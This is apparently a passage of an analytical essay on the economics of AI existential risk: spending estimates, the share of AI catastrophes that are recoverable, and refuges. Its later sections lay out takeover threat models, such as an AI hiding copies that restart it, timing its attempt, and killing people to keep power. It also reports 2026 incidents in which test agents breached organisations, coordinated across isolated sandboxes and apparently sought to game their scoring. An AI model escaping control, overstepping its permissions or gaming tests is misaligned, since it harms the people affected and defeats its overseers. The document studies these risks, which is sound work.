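Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the risk as American agencies do when they assess safety rules, counting a saved life as worth about $10 million. At that value, the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person (about $85,000). The payment protects about 40 remaining years of life, so people could spread it out. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well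 the spending works.

He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but the response shows that people will accept large costs to reduce a risk of this size.

In his model, a single moment of danger comes after a number of years, ten in the baseline. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep moving money into risk reduction until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth as much as the safety it buys. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, this condition is

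s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the extinction risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180. The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and is the only one of the three that describes what the money achieves. Jones first tries a low elasticity of 0.01. With a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

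The full calculation replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. In the baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of a 1 percent extinction risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The elasticity at this level of spending is 0.275, more than 27 times the value in the rough calculation. The higher elasticity more than accounts for the rise in spending from 1.8 percent, so most of the case for spending 15.8 percent comes from an assumption about how well the spending works.

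If a year's GDP eliminated 20 percent of the removable risk instead of the baseline 50 percent, the best share would be 7.2 percent. If it eliminated 80 percent, the best share would be 12.5 percent, also below the baseline result, because a smaller budget would eliminate most of that risk. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

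Sometimes the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth to give up. In the model, this happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If it were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing.

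Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. He made every value equally likely within the ranges he assumed, which were 0 to 2 percent for the extinction risk, 0 to 100 percent for the removable share of that risk, and 0 to 0.99 for ξ. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, where a low risk is combined with ineffective spending. Because these results depend on the assumed ranges and equal weighting, the 33.1 percent is not the probability that safety work would waste money. When Jones lets the extinction risk go as high as 10 percent, average optimal spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8 percent.

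Applying Jones's model to the American economy, which produces about $29 trillion a year, implies that the first billion dollars removes about 0.001 basis points of risk at baseline values. Even the most favourable values in Jones's ranges imply about 0.03. In the AI safety submodel of the resilience papers, the next billion removes around 18 basis points, more than 10,000 times the baseline figure. At that rate, about $2 billion would remove the 33 basis points that $46 trillion removes in Jones's baseline.

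Part of this gap comes from the shape of Jones's curve, which is almost straight at the start. The thousandth billion dollars therefore achieves nearly as much as the first, whereas with logarithmic returns the early billions achieve far more than the later ones. The curve suits budgets of trillions of dollars but is a poor guide to the next billion in a small field. His case for spending more doesn't depend on optimism about safety research. But it also doesn't favour prevention over preparedness, because a food plan that lowered everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point would be worth the same $100,000 per person.

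*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, adds the benefits of AI to the calculation. They imagine a benevolent planner who can raise economic growth to perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year, but only by accepting some risk that AI takes over and humanity dies out. They ask how much risk the planner would tolerate and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

A simplified version shows what the first answer depends on. Suppose the future is worth A without advanced AI, B with AI that serves human interests, and 0 after extinction. The planner should accept a risk p if (1 − p) × B is greater than A, so the highest tolerable risk is

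1 − A / B.

If B is 25 percent higher than A, the planner should tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent. The ratio of B to A depends on how much good additional wealth can do. If there is a limit to how well off a person can be at any one time, B can't be enormously larger than A, and the tolerable risk stays well below 100 percent. Without such a limit, B could be a thousand times A, and the planner would then accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction.

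Growiec and Prettner's main result assumes a degree of risk aversion they consider realistic. Under that assumption, the planner in their model would pay a great deal to avoid extinction and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. Growth can outweigh the risk only when they remove the model's limit on well-being, and even then the planner would pay a large amount to reduce the risk.

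They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. This follows only if safety research can lower the risk for less than the planner is willing to pay, and neither of their two questions is about how much risk a given budget removes. They also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would grow much faster than human ones. The takeovers they consider are therefore total losses of control, after which recovery preparedness could achieve nothing.

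Other estimates of willingness to pay are easier to convert into basis points of existential risk removed per billion dollars. According to a calculation in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would pass an American government cost-benefit test at any price up to $16.5 trillion, the value of 3.3 million American lives at $5 million each. A project could therefore pass by removing as little as 0.006 basis points per billion dollars. To save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's recommended charities, it would have to cost less than $234 billion per percentage point, or remove at least 0.4 basis points per billion. *Thresholds 1*, a post that applies the standards of the charity evaluator SoGive, starts from £5,000 per life and reaches £4 billion per basis point, or about 0.2 basis points per billion dollars.

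These thresholds count only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future people must decide how heavily to discount them, and that choice can outweigh every other consideration. One reply to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (Linch Zhang, 2021; EA is short for effective altruism) assumes a steady population of 10 billion and values each year of a person's life at $10,000. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, removing one basis point of risk is worth $333 billion. Lowering the rate to 0.01 percent, with the same assumptions about AI and safety research, raises that value to $100 trillion.

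### What funders' figures measure

Three figures often appear in discussions of what the next dollar achieves: Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" (0.05 basis points per billion dollars), a funding bar from the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2 basis points), and an estimate from the website Impact List (about 8 basis points). Only Impact List's figure is an estimate of what spending on AI safety achieves.

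Open Philanthropy's figure dates from a January 2021 interview with one of its researchers, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away does the least good. Spending a dollar today leaves one less to spend at the end, so the foundation should fund everything that does more good than its last dollar would and save the rest of its money.

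To value that dollar, Cotra looked for a project that could absorb a very large sum without its returns falling much. She wanted a counterpart to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could do so on almost any scale. She settled on research to shorten the time between the discovery of a new pathogen and the first use of a vaccine or antiviral drug. The process takes several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending could reduce it to a month or a few weeks.

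The estimate assumes that the world will develop this ability eventually and that the money brings it forward by several months or a year. The benefit is therefore limited to part of the existential risk from pathogens in that short period. Suppose this risk is 2 basis points a year and the new technology would remove half of it. Having the technology a year sooner would gain one basis point. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

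Cotra estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. Saving the world for certain means removing 10,000 basis points of risk, so each basis point costs $20 billion, and $1 billion removes 0.05 basis points. According to Zhang's discussion, the estimate also works out to $25,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people, about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Malaria nets would therefore be the better buy if only present lives counted.

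Cotra intended the 0.05 as a conservative figure for biosecurity, though it is sometimes mistaken for Open Philanthropy's view of AI safety. She said that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. She had just started a second estimate, focused on AI, in which about ten projects would each receive a tenth of the money.

The Rethink Priorities bar appears in *Speedrun*, the post in which Marie Buhl made her rough estimate for resilient food. She compared her result with a bar of $500 million per basis point and a stricter one of $100 million, or 2 and 10 basis points per billion dollars. The post is part of *Scalable longtermist projects*, Rethink Priorities' autumn 2022 series of quick studies meant to find projects worth launching.

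A bar is the lowest return that a funder will accept. If the funder chooses well, nearly everything it supports should do better, so the bar is a poor guide to the average grant's return. The bar also depends on how much money the funder has. If Rethink Priorities' funders received another $50 billion, they would run out of projects that clear the old bar and have to lower it, even though safety research would be no less effective. Buhl herself noted that the bar was probably out of date because the funding situation had changed since she wrote.

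She doesn't explain how her team set the figure, but it falls within the range of $100 million to $1 billion that her colleague Zhang had suggested a year earlier. Zhang did explain his range. He started with a project that people had once thought too expensive to fund and later thought worth funding. He worked backwards from that change of opinion, then adjusted for his own optimism about the project and for the money he expected to become available.

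A friend of his divided all the money available to effective altruists by the remaining existential risk, then adjusted for the difference between marginal and average spending. Dividing $50 billion by a remaining risk of one in six gives $30 million per basis point. This calculation assumes that spending all the money would remove all the risk, but how much risk the money would remove is what the estimate needs to establish.

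Zhang's discussion contains other, similar estimates. One participant gave a gut estimate of $1 billion per basis point. Another got $34 million to $340 million by assuming that grants to reduce existential risk are 10 to 100 times as effective as grants for global health, but warned that this was the wrong method. Elsewhere on the Effective Altruism Forum, a cost-effectiveness table gives a general funding bar of $125 to $1,250 per life saved, which equals $100 million to $1 billion per basis point for a world of 8 billion people.

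The estimates largely agree, but they probably aren't independent. In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that his range was off the cuff and not robust, and that others relying on it could cause an information cascade, in which each person treats the others' agreement as evidence. He also thought the true cost of reducing existential risk was more likely to be above his range than below it.

Impact List ranks donors by the lives their donations are expected to save, and its maintainer uses language models to work out many of the estimates. Its estimate for AI safety is $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. Denkenberger compared this newer estimate with the resilience papers in 2026.

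The site also has an estimate for resilience, which shows how much such figures depend on judgement. It starts with Buhl's $260 million per basis point for demonstrating resilient foods, then assumes that a donation to an organisation working on resilient food achieves a third as much per dollar as her project, and that strong work on other kinds of resilience achieves half as much as that donation. This gives about 1.3 basis points per billion dollars for resilient food and 0.6 for other kinds of resilience. On Impact List's figures, AI safety is 6 to 13 times as cost-effective as resilience, whereas three of the four sets of inputs in the resilience papers favoured resilience.

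Denkenberger objected to both reductions. He argued that resilient food organisations have received so little money that their next dollar should achieve more than Buhl estimated, and that other resilience work should be about as cost-effective as food. If he is right about both, resilience would reach at least 4 basis points per billion, and AI safety would be at most twice as cost-effective. Neither side had data on the effects of past spending. Buhl's estimate also concerns nuclear winter, so the dispute does not directly address recovery from an AI catastrophe.

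| Figure | Basis points per billion dollars | What it measures | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, 2021 | 0.05 | A conservative return on a very large budget | Faster responses to new pathogens |
| Rethink Priorities' bar, 2022 | 2 (stricter bar: 10) | The lowest return worth funding | An unexplained threshold, within Zhang's range |
| Impact List, 2026 | About 8 | The effect of money spent on AI safety | A chain of judgements |

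### Why the figures differ so much

Excluding the stricter bar, the highest figure in the table is more than 160 times the lowest. Diminishing returns could explain only some of this gap. If AI safety gained 8 basis points per billion dollars after the world had spent $3 billion, logarithmic returns would not bring the figure down to 0.05 until spending approached $500 billion, far more than Open Philanthropy could ever give. The rest of the gap has to come from the other differences between the estimates. Cotra chose a smaller hazard than AI, counted only the benefit of having a technology slightly sooner, and wanted a number more likely to be too low than too high.

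If AI safety spending really achieves 8 basis points per billion, it exceeds a bar of 2, as a good grant should, so the gap between the two figures needs no explanation.

A funder comparing AI safety with recovery preparedness should therefore set aside the first two figures. This leaves Impact List's 8 and two estimates from the 2021 submodel, a median of 4 and a figure of 18 from multiplying the mean inputs. All three are within a factor of five of each other, but each depends on someone's opinion about how much safety research helps, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or seen research prevent one.

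Estimates of how much risk a researcher removes vary widely. In Zhang's discussion, one participant said he would be at least twice as worried about AI if the whole community of existential risk researchers, roughly 100 people, vanished along with all its past work. If the risk from AI is now 5 percent, his answer implies that they have removed at least 500 basis points, or 5 each. In the submodel, a new researcher removes about a tenth of one basis point. The first few people in a field should achieve more than later ones, but a 50-fold difference is still large.

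### Alignment and governance separately

None of the three figures separates technical alignment from governance. The only figure for governance alone is a commenter's guess on *Thresholds 1* that work to slow down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. This equals 1,000 basis points per billion dollars, more than 100 times Impact List's figure for AI safety.

The estimate could not hold for a whole billion dollars, because a thousand basis points is ten percentage points, more than the entire AI risk in the resilience papers. It is possible for the first few million dollars, since the participant's main argument was that hardly anyone was doing this work. But he gave no calculation to support it.

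The lack of separate estimates matters because the two kinds of work probably have different returns. Alignment research consists of many problems that people can work on one at a time, and Cotton-Barratt expected logarithmic returns in that situation. A campaign for a law or treaty is closer to all or nothing. Spending a hundred million dollars may change nothing if the law fails, but a much smaller sum may achieve a great deal if it tips a close vote. The submodel estimates the effect of doubling the number of researchers, a method that doesn't fit such campaigns well.

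Governance also causes losses that don't appear in a funder's budget. If a campaign delayed advanced AI by five years, the funder would pay only for the campaign, but everyone would go without the technology's benefits for those years. Growiec and Prettner's planner would count this loss, and might still choose the delay. A figure in basis points per dollar donated leaves it out, and so understates what society as a whole would give up to slow AI.

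### How much the world spends now

Because returns diminish, a funder needs to know how much money the field has already received to estimate what the next dollar will achieve. The available totals are poor. In the early 2020s, the contributor who calculated the government cost-benefit threshold estimated that spending on the top priorities for reducing existential risk was less than $300 million a year. That figure covered all existential risks and is far too old to use for 2026. The $3 billion in the resilience papers is not comparable because it represents 500 whole careers in AI safety.

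Denkenberger expects the world to spend far more than that, but he gave no total for either 2025 or 2026. Any total would depend mainly on how one counts safety staff at AI companies. Impact List counts their work at 0.3 of its cost, presumably because some of it serves the companies' commercial interests or would have happened anyway. If companies spend $1 billion a year on safety and everyone else spends $200 million, the total is $1.2 billion at full weight, $500 million at Impact List's weight, and $200 million with company work excluded. If returns are logarithmic and spending continues at the same rate for several years, the next dollar would look about a sixth as valuable under the highest total as under the lowest.

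Figures exist for individual resilience projects, but there is no total for resilience spending in 2025 or 2026. Buhl reported in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had given about $3 million to a team at Penn State University for research on emergency food. ALLFED has proposed budgets for resilient foods of $1 million to $30 million for planning and $10 million to $100 million each for research and for development. A total that included national grain reserves and backup generators would be very large, but most of that spending is for ordinary shortages and power cuts and would not sustain a country that lost its harvests or electricity grid for years.

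## How likely a loss of control is to be partial

Most estimates so far treat an AI catastrophe as final. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of q, the share of AI catastrophes that leave people able to rebuild. The figures that seem closest to it measure how many people would survive, not whether they could rebuild.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI system releases an engineered virus and tries to seize factories and power stations in the confusion. Two billion people die, but soldiers and engineers destroy the data centres that run the system. This is a partial loss of control, because about six billion people remain and no AI stops them from governing themselves. If a different AI system took over five years later, the first event would still count as partial, but the recovery would be less valuable.

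In another case, governments stop a rogue AI by cutting the power across whole continents. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher puts such a shutdown in Class 2, the highest of his three classes of response, and expects it to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. The AI could still come back once power is restored, because it might have hidden pieces of itself on millions of consumer devices before the shutdown, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when governments relax. People could prevent this by leaving the networks off indefinitely, or by replacing the network and computing equipment before reconnecting anything. Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the damage was already close to existential. The loss is total if the AI's return is practically certain, but partial if survivors have a real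 chance of preventing it, even if they later fail.

A takeover that leaves everyone alive but permanently without power is total, however comfortably people live.

The last case is a slow loss of influence with no disaster. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years while people lose the skills and authority to overrule it. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, handing over decisions is not by itself a permanent loss. People may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the systems, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes total when all three are permanently gone. Before then, people might take back control with little harm, in which case there was no catastrophe, or they might cause a famine by switching off systems on which the food supply depends, which would be a partial loss of control.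 But if the slow loss continues until it is total, no disaster happens along the way, so there is no point at which anyone would open a food store or leave a refuge.

| Case | Deaths | Can people regain control? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed takeover | Possibly billions | Yes | Partial |
| Shutdown that destroys the power grid | Possibly billions | Yes, if they can keep the AI from returning | Usually partial |
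| Takeover that spares people | Few or none | No | Total |
| Slow loss of influence | None | Not once it is permanent | Total |

The two deadliest cases are the recoverable ones. This partly reflects which cases are in the table, but there is also a reason to expect it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning without doing so. A weak system may need violence and still lose, while a much stronger one may win without a fight and keep control permanently, so a low expected death toll can go with a low q.

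### What would happen to people after a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die and humanity would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct within 300 years. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but the notes describe the routes to mass death more explicitly than most discussions do.

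The largest contribution comes from industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and people would die as a by-product unless the AIs had some reason to spare them. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough.

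He gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a weak motive to keep people alive. They might care about people slightly, or expect a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation. He gives a 20 percent chance that a weak motive would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing against each other, or never get around to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that people survive for this reason. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25 percent, which includes a 15 percent chance of extinction.

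AIs might also kill people during a takeover, to help it succeed or to keep power afterwards. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects this to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Some AIs might also want to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. This adds an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

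The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, which brings the expected share of people who die to about half. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and the chance of an outcome like extinction to about 25 percent.

Readers who expect everyone to die made two main replies. The first is that the weak motive might not lead an AI to spend anything on people. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it but prefer an extra galaxy more, and a billionth of the reachable universe could amount to a galaxy. Greenblatt answers that he means AIs that would spend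 a tiny fraction of their resources on people however rich they became. He argues that humans often care in this way, since few would wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy. His critics think an AI is unlikely to share this human trait. One reader on Redwood Research's website put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

The other reply is that an AI might have reason to kill nearly everyone during a takeover. If it were only slightly more capable than humanity, it would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Mass killing would remove that danger once robots could keep its factories running. Leaders of human coups hold back because they need people to rule over, a need an AI doesn't have. Greenblatt answers that an AI could build up control gradually, and that mass killing along the way might provoke a stronger response.

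If Greenblatt's critics are right, a takeover would kill far more people than he expects, but q stays the same. His 25 percent and their near-certainty both assume a successful takeover, which is always a total loss of control. The dispute affects how many people would live under AI rule, and so what the future would be worth in those cases. Even if the AIs went into space and left people to run the Earth, that would be the AIs' decision, and stocks of food and radios would do little to bring it about.

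### Can a catastrophic takeover attempt fail?

A loss of control is partial only if the AI is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but not to win permanently. Developers' systems may pass through this range of ability quickly, or a system may avoid acting until it is beyond the range. Either would make q low.

A capable system would have good reasons to wait, because an early attempt would expose it, while a later one could succeed before anyone responded. After winning, it would have reason to remove anyone able to build a rival. Greenblatt notes that even an AI that fell short of full power might exterminate most people to protect its position, which could turn a partial takeover into a total one. If the AI's industrial expansion then destroyed the biosphere, even a settlement on a remote island could not outlast it.

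Repeated attempts also make a low q more likely. Failed attempts raise q only when they do catastrophic damage, so if a hundred small attempts fail harmlessly and the next succeeds, the result is one total catastrophe and no partial ones.

However, some AI systems may be unable to wait for a better chance of success. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks. Competition could have the same effect, since an AI that expects a rival may take over has a reason to attempt its own takeover first. He also describes a short period after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built backups. A takeover attempt during this period could do great harm and still fail.

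It might do so by starting a nuclear war, as one reader suggested in reply to Greenblatt's notes. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. If the AI then lost, the survivors would face something like the nuclear winter in the resilience models, and parts of the AI might still be active.

Two other arguments for a high q are weaker than they look. One is that an AI would find it hard to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and it would gain little by pursuing them. This is a good argument against extinction, but an AI could leave those people alone and still control the rest of the planet. The other is that AIs may have some motive to spare people. Such a motive could help recovery by making a failed takeover attempt less deadly, but it would not make the attempt more likely to fail.

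Engineering could make a loss of control more likely to be partial. Gruetzemacher proposes robots that stop working unless hardware under human control keeps renewing their permission to operate, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand. If such measures worked against a highly capable AI, some losses of control that would have been total would be partial instead, so q depends partly on prevention efforts.

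### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Some forecasting surveys include separate questions about AI catastrophe and AI extinction, but the difference between the two forecasts may not be a reliable estimate of q. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the best-known example, a tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

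Rose Hadshar and the institute summarise the AI forecasts. The last column below is one minus the ratio of the two medians.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Catastrophes that stop short of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 75% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 82% |
| AI experts who best predicted others' forecasts | 3% | 0.24% | 92% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts | 1.82% | 0.088% | 95% |

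The groups disagree widely about the size of the risk, but they all expect most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The expected share that leaves survivors is higher for earlier dates. For catastrophes by 2030, it is 94 percent among experts and 99 percent among superforecasters, which fits the idea that early systems could do great harm without being able to kill everyone. But by the superforecasters' median forecasts, an AI catastrophe is still almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

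These percentages are rough. A ratio of medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio, and people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, estimates of extinction risk in a separate survey of the public were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts are probably less sensitive to wording, but any such effect could distort the extinction forecasts most, because they are the smallest.

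Even with perfect forecasts, the last column would not equal q, for several reasons:

- It includes misuse. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, AI would have contributed to the catastrophe, but people would not have lost control of it.
- It omits takeovers with few deaths. These are total losses of control, but they count neither as catastrophes nor as extinctions.
- It counts a takeover that kills half of humanity and rules the rest as a catastrophe short of extinction, although nobody can recover from it.
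- It omits partial losses of control that kill less than 10 percent of people, such as a grid shutdown with a well-managed aftermath.
- It treats a world with 4,000 survivors as extinct. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, also put the death of all humans and of almost all humans in one category. For recovery the distinction is essential, because a few thousand people who outlived the AI might rebuild.

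The first three make the column higher than q, and the last two make it lower. The first three probably matter more, as a calculation with Greenblatt's figures suggests. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, and AI causes extinction only through takeover, the experts' 3 percent chance of extinction implies a 12 percent chance of takeover. Catastrophes short of extinction have a 9 percent chance. Even if all of those were partial losses of control, q would be only 9 / (9 + 12), or 43 percent. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 54 percent.

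But some of the 9 percent must be something other than partial losses of control. If half of the takeovers that leave survivors kill more than 10 percent of humanity, those takeovers account for 4.5 of the 9 points. If a third of the remaining 4.5 points is misuse, 3 points are left for partial losses of control, and q is 3 / (3 + 12), or 20 percent. For superforecasters, q is 34 percent.

If every takeover ended in extinction, the experts' forecasts would imply only a 3 percent chance of takeover, and the upper limit on q would rise from 43 to 75 percent. With these forecasts held fixed, the upper limit on q falls if takeovers are less deadly, because the same chance of extinction then implies a higher chance of takeovers that leave people alive but powerless.

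This calculation combines different people's opinions about different periods. Greenblatt allows 300 years for extinction, while the tournament's questions stopped at 2100, so the forecasts may imply a takeover probability above 12 percent and a lower q. Partial losses with fewer deaths would raise q.

Newer surveys do not settle how likely a loss of control is to be partial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. The threshold for a catastrophe is again the death of 10 percent of humanity, but the post gives no forecast for extinction. When asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in infrastructure. Many such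 events would involve no loss of control.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it. The sceptics' median chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, so a temporary disaster and permanent subjugation could both qualify. The popular term "p(doom)" is even vaguer, because some people use it to mean extinction and others a wider range of outcomes (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

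### The incidents of 2026

AI systems escaped their developers' control several times in 2026, and people regained it each time. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

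The July break-in resembles an example Gruetzemacher gives of a Class 0 incident, the lowest in his scheme. In the example, an agent spreads malicious software from a data centre. Its developers detect and terminate the agent without anyone having to shut down a power grid or a national network, and they move later tests to a more secure environment.

These incidents weaken one argument for a q of zero, which depends on AI systems avoiding open conflict until they can win. The July agents attacked a real company long before they could have held on to anything. But METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents with that aim would have little reason to hide copies of themselves or resist shutdown, so the July agents' behaviour is weak evidence about how a system that wants lasting control would act.

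The incidents are almost no evidence of how large q is. None of them was a catastrophe, so none counts in the fraction. Similarly, we couldn't infer how often cities recover from fires that destroy most of them from the fact that firefighters put out nearly all kitchen fires. The incidents are also a selected sample, since people can investigate and publish only the incidents they survive with their institutions intact.

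The outcome of the July attack is more reassuring than the time OpenAI took to trace it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A more capable system trying to spread could have copied itself elsewhere during that week.

### A range for q

A defensible range for q is 5 to 40 percent. It is the product of three fractions that nobody has measured, so each is a judgement based on the arguments above.

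| Fraction | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophes that involve an open, destructive attempt to take control, or a shutdown with similar damage | 50% | 80% |
| Of those, cases in which people stop the AI | 20% | 60% |
| Of those, cases that leave a real chance of keeping it stopped and rebuilding | 50% | 85% |
| **q** | **5%** | **About 40%** |

The low end assumes that half of all AI catastrophes are losses of control that are slow or kill almost no one. It also assumes that most systems wait to act until they are likely to win, and that hidden copies or ruined surroundings make recovery hopeless in half of the cases where people stop the AI. The estimate could be even lower, and q would be zero if every takeover were irreversible, as Growiec and Prettner assume, and AI catastrophes consisted only of successful takeovers. But after the incidents of 2026, it is hard to be sure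 that no AI will ever do catastrophic damage and then lose.

The high end is based on the assumptions that competition or the threat of replacement drives many systems to act too early, that people keep physical control of power and computing, and that they can remove what remains of the AI afterwards. Of the two figures derived from the tournament forecasts, the experts' 20 percent is near the middle of the range and the superforecasters' 34 percent is towards the upper end. For the value to be well above 40 percent, people would have to win most of the violent conflicts, and slow, bloodless losses of control would have to be rare.

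## What refuges cost, whether they would survive and when they would matter

A refuge is of no use after a total loss of control, and after a partial one it still has to survive and change the outcome. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not have done so alone. If any of these conditions fails, Beckstead sees no compelling reason to build the refuge.

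For AI, the chance of a suitable catastrophe is p × q, the chance that the refuge survives it is s, and the chance that the refuge makes the difference is d.

### The case for refuges

Beckstead was replying to three authors who wanted refuges. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a disaster might leave a population close to the minimum needed for humanity to survive. If so, a small group with enough supplies could determine whether humanity survived.

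Jason Matheny argued in 2007 that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. He knew of no refuge that was remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. Hanson had suggested that as few as 100 permanent residents would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes, and Matheny pointed out that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. A hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but he considered that a small setback compared with extinction.

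Karim Jebari based his 2014 case for refuges on engineering safety. Engineers divide a system into separate compartments so that one failure can't spread through all of it, as bulkheads do in a ship. Isolated underground settlements would do the same for humanity, and they might work against dangers that nobody has foreseen. The argument is attractive for AI because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. Beckstead replies that refuges are poorly suited to nearly all the sudden, destructive catastrophes that people have thought of, so they would probably be poorly suited to the others too. Refuges may also protect less well against AI than bulkheads do against water, because an AI could deliberately look for a way around them.

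Interest in refuges revived in 2022, mainly because of engineered pandemics. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley agree with the many people who expect a self-sustaining settlement on Mars to reduce biological risk substantially. But they argue that the same infrastructure on Earth would give almost as much protection at a much lower cost.

In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a working group of Linch Zhang and two others lists three purposes for a refuge. Scientists could develop medicines there during a pandemic, a core of people and knowledge could help rebuild after a collapse, and valuable ideas and moral outlooks could survive. The group finds all three plausible but gives more weight to developing medicines and preserving moral outlooks than to rebuilding. It limits its main claim to risks from "non-agentic sources",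 meaning dangers that don't pursue goals, which excludes an AI system trying to take control.

### Overkill and underkill

Beckstead goes through the catastrophes that other authors had proposed and asks whether a refuge could survive each one and matter afterwards.

In what he calls overkill scenarios, the people in the refuge would die too. His examples include self-copying nanomachines that consume the biosphere and a physics experiment that destroys the planet. He puts runaway AI and alien invasion in the same category because he thinks such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble killing any survivors.

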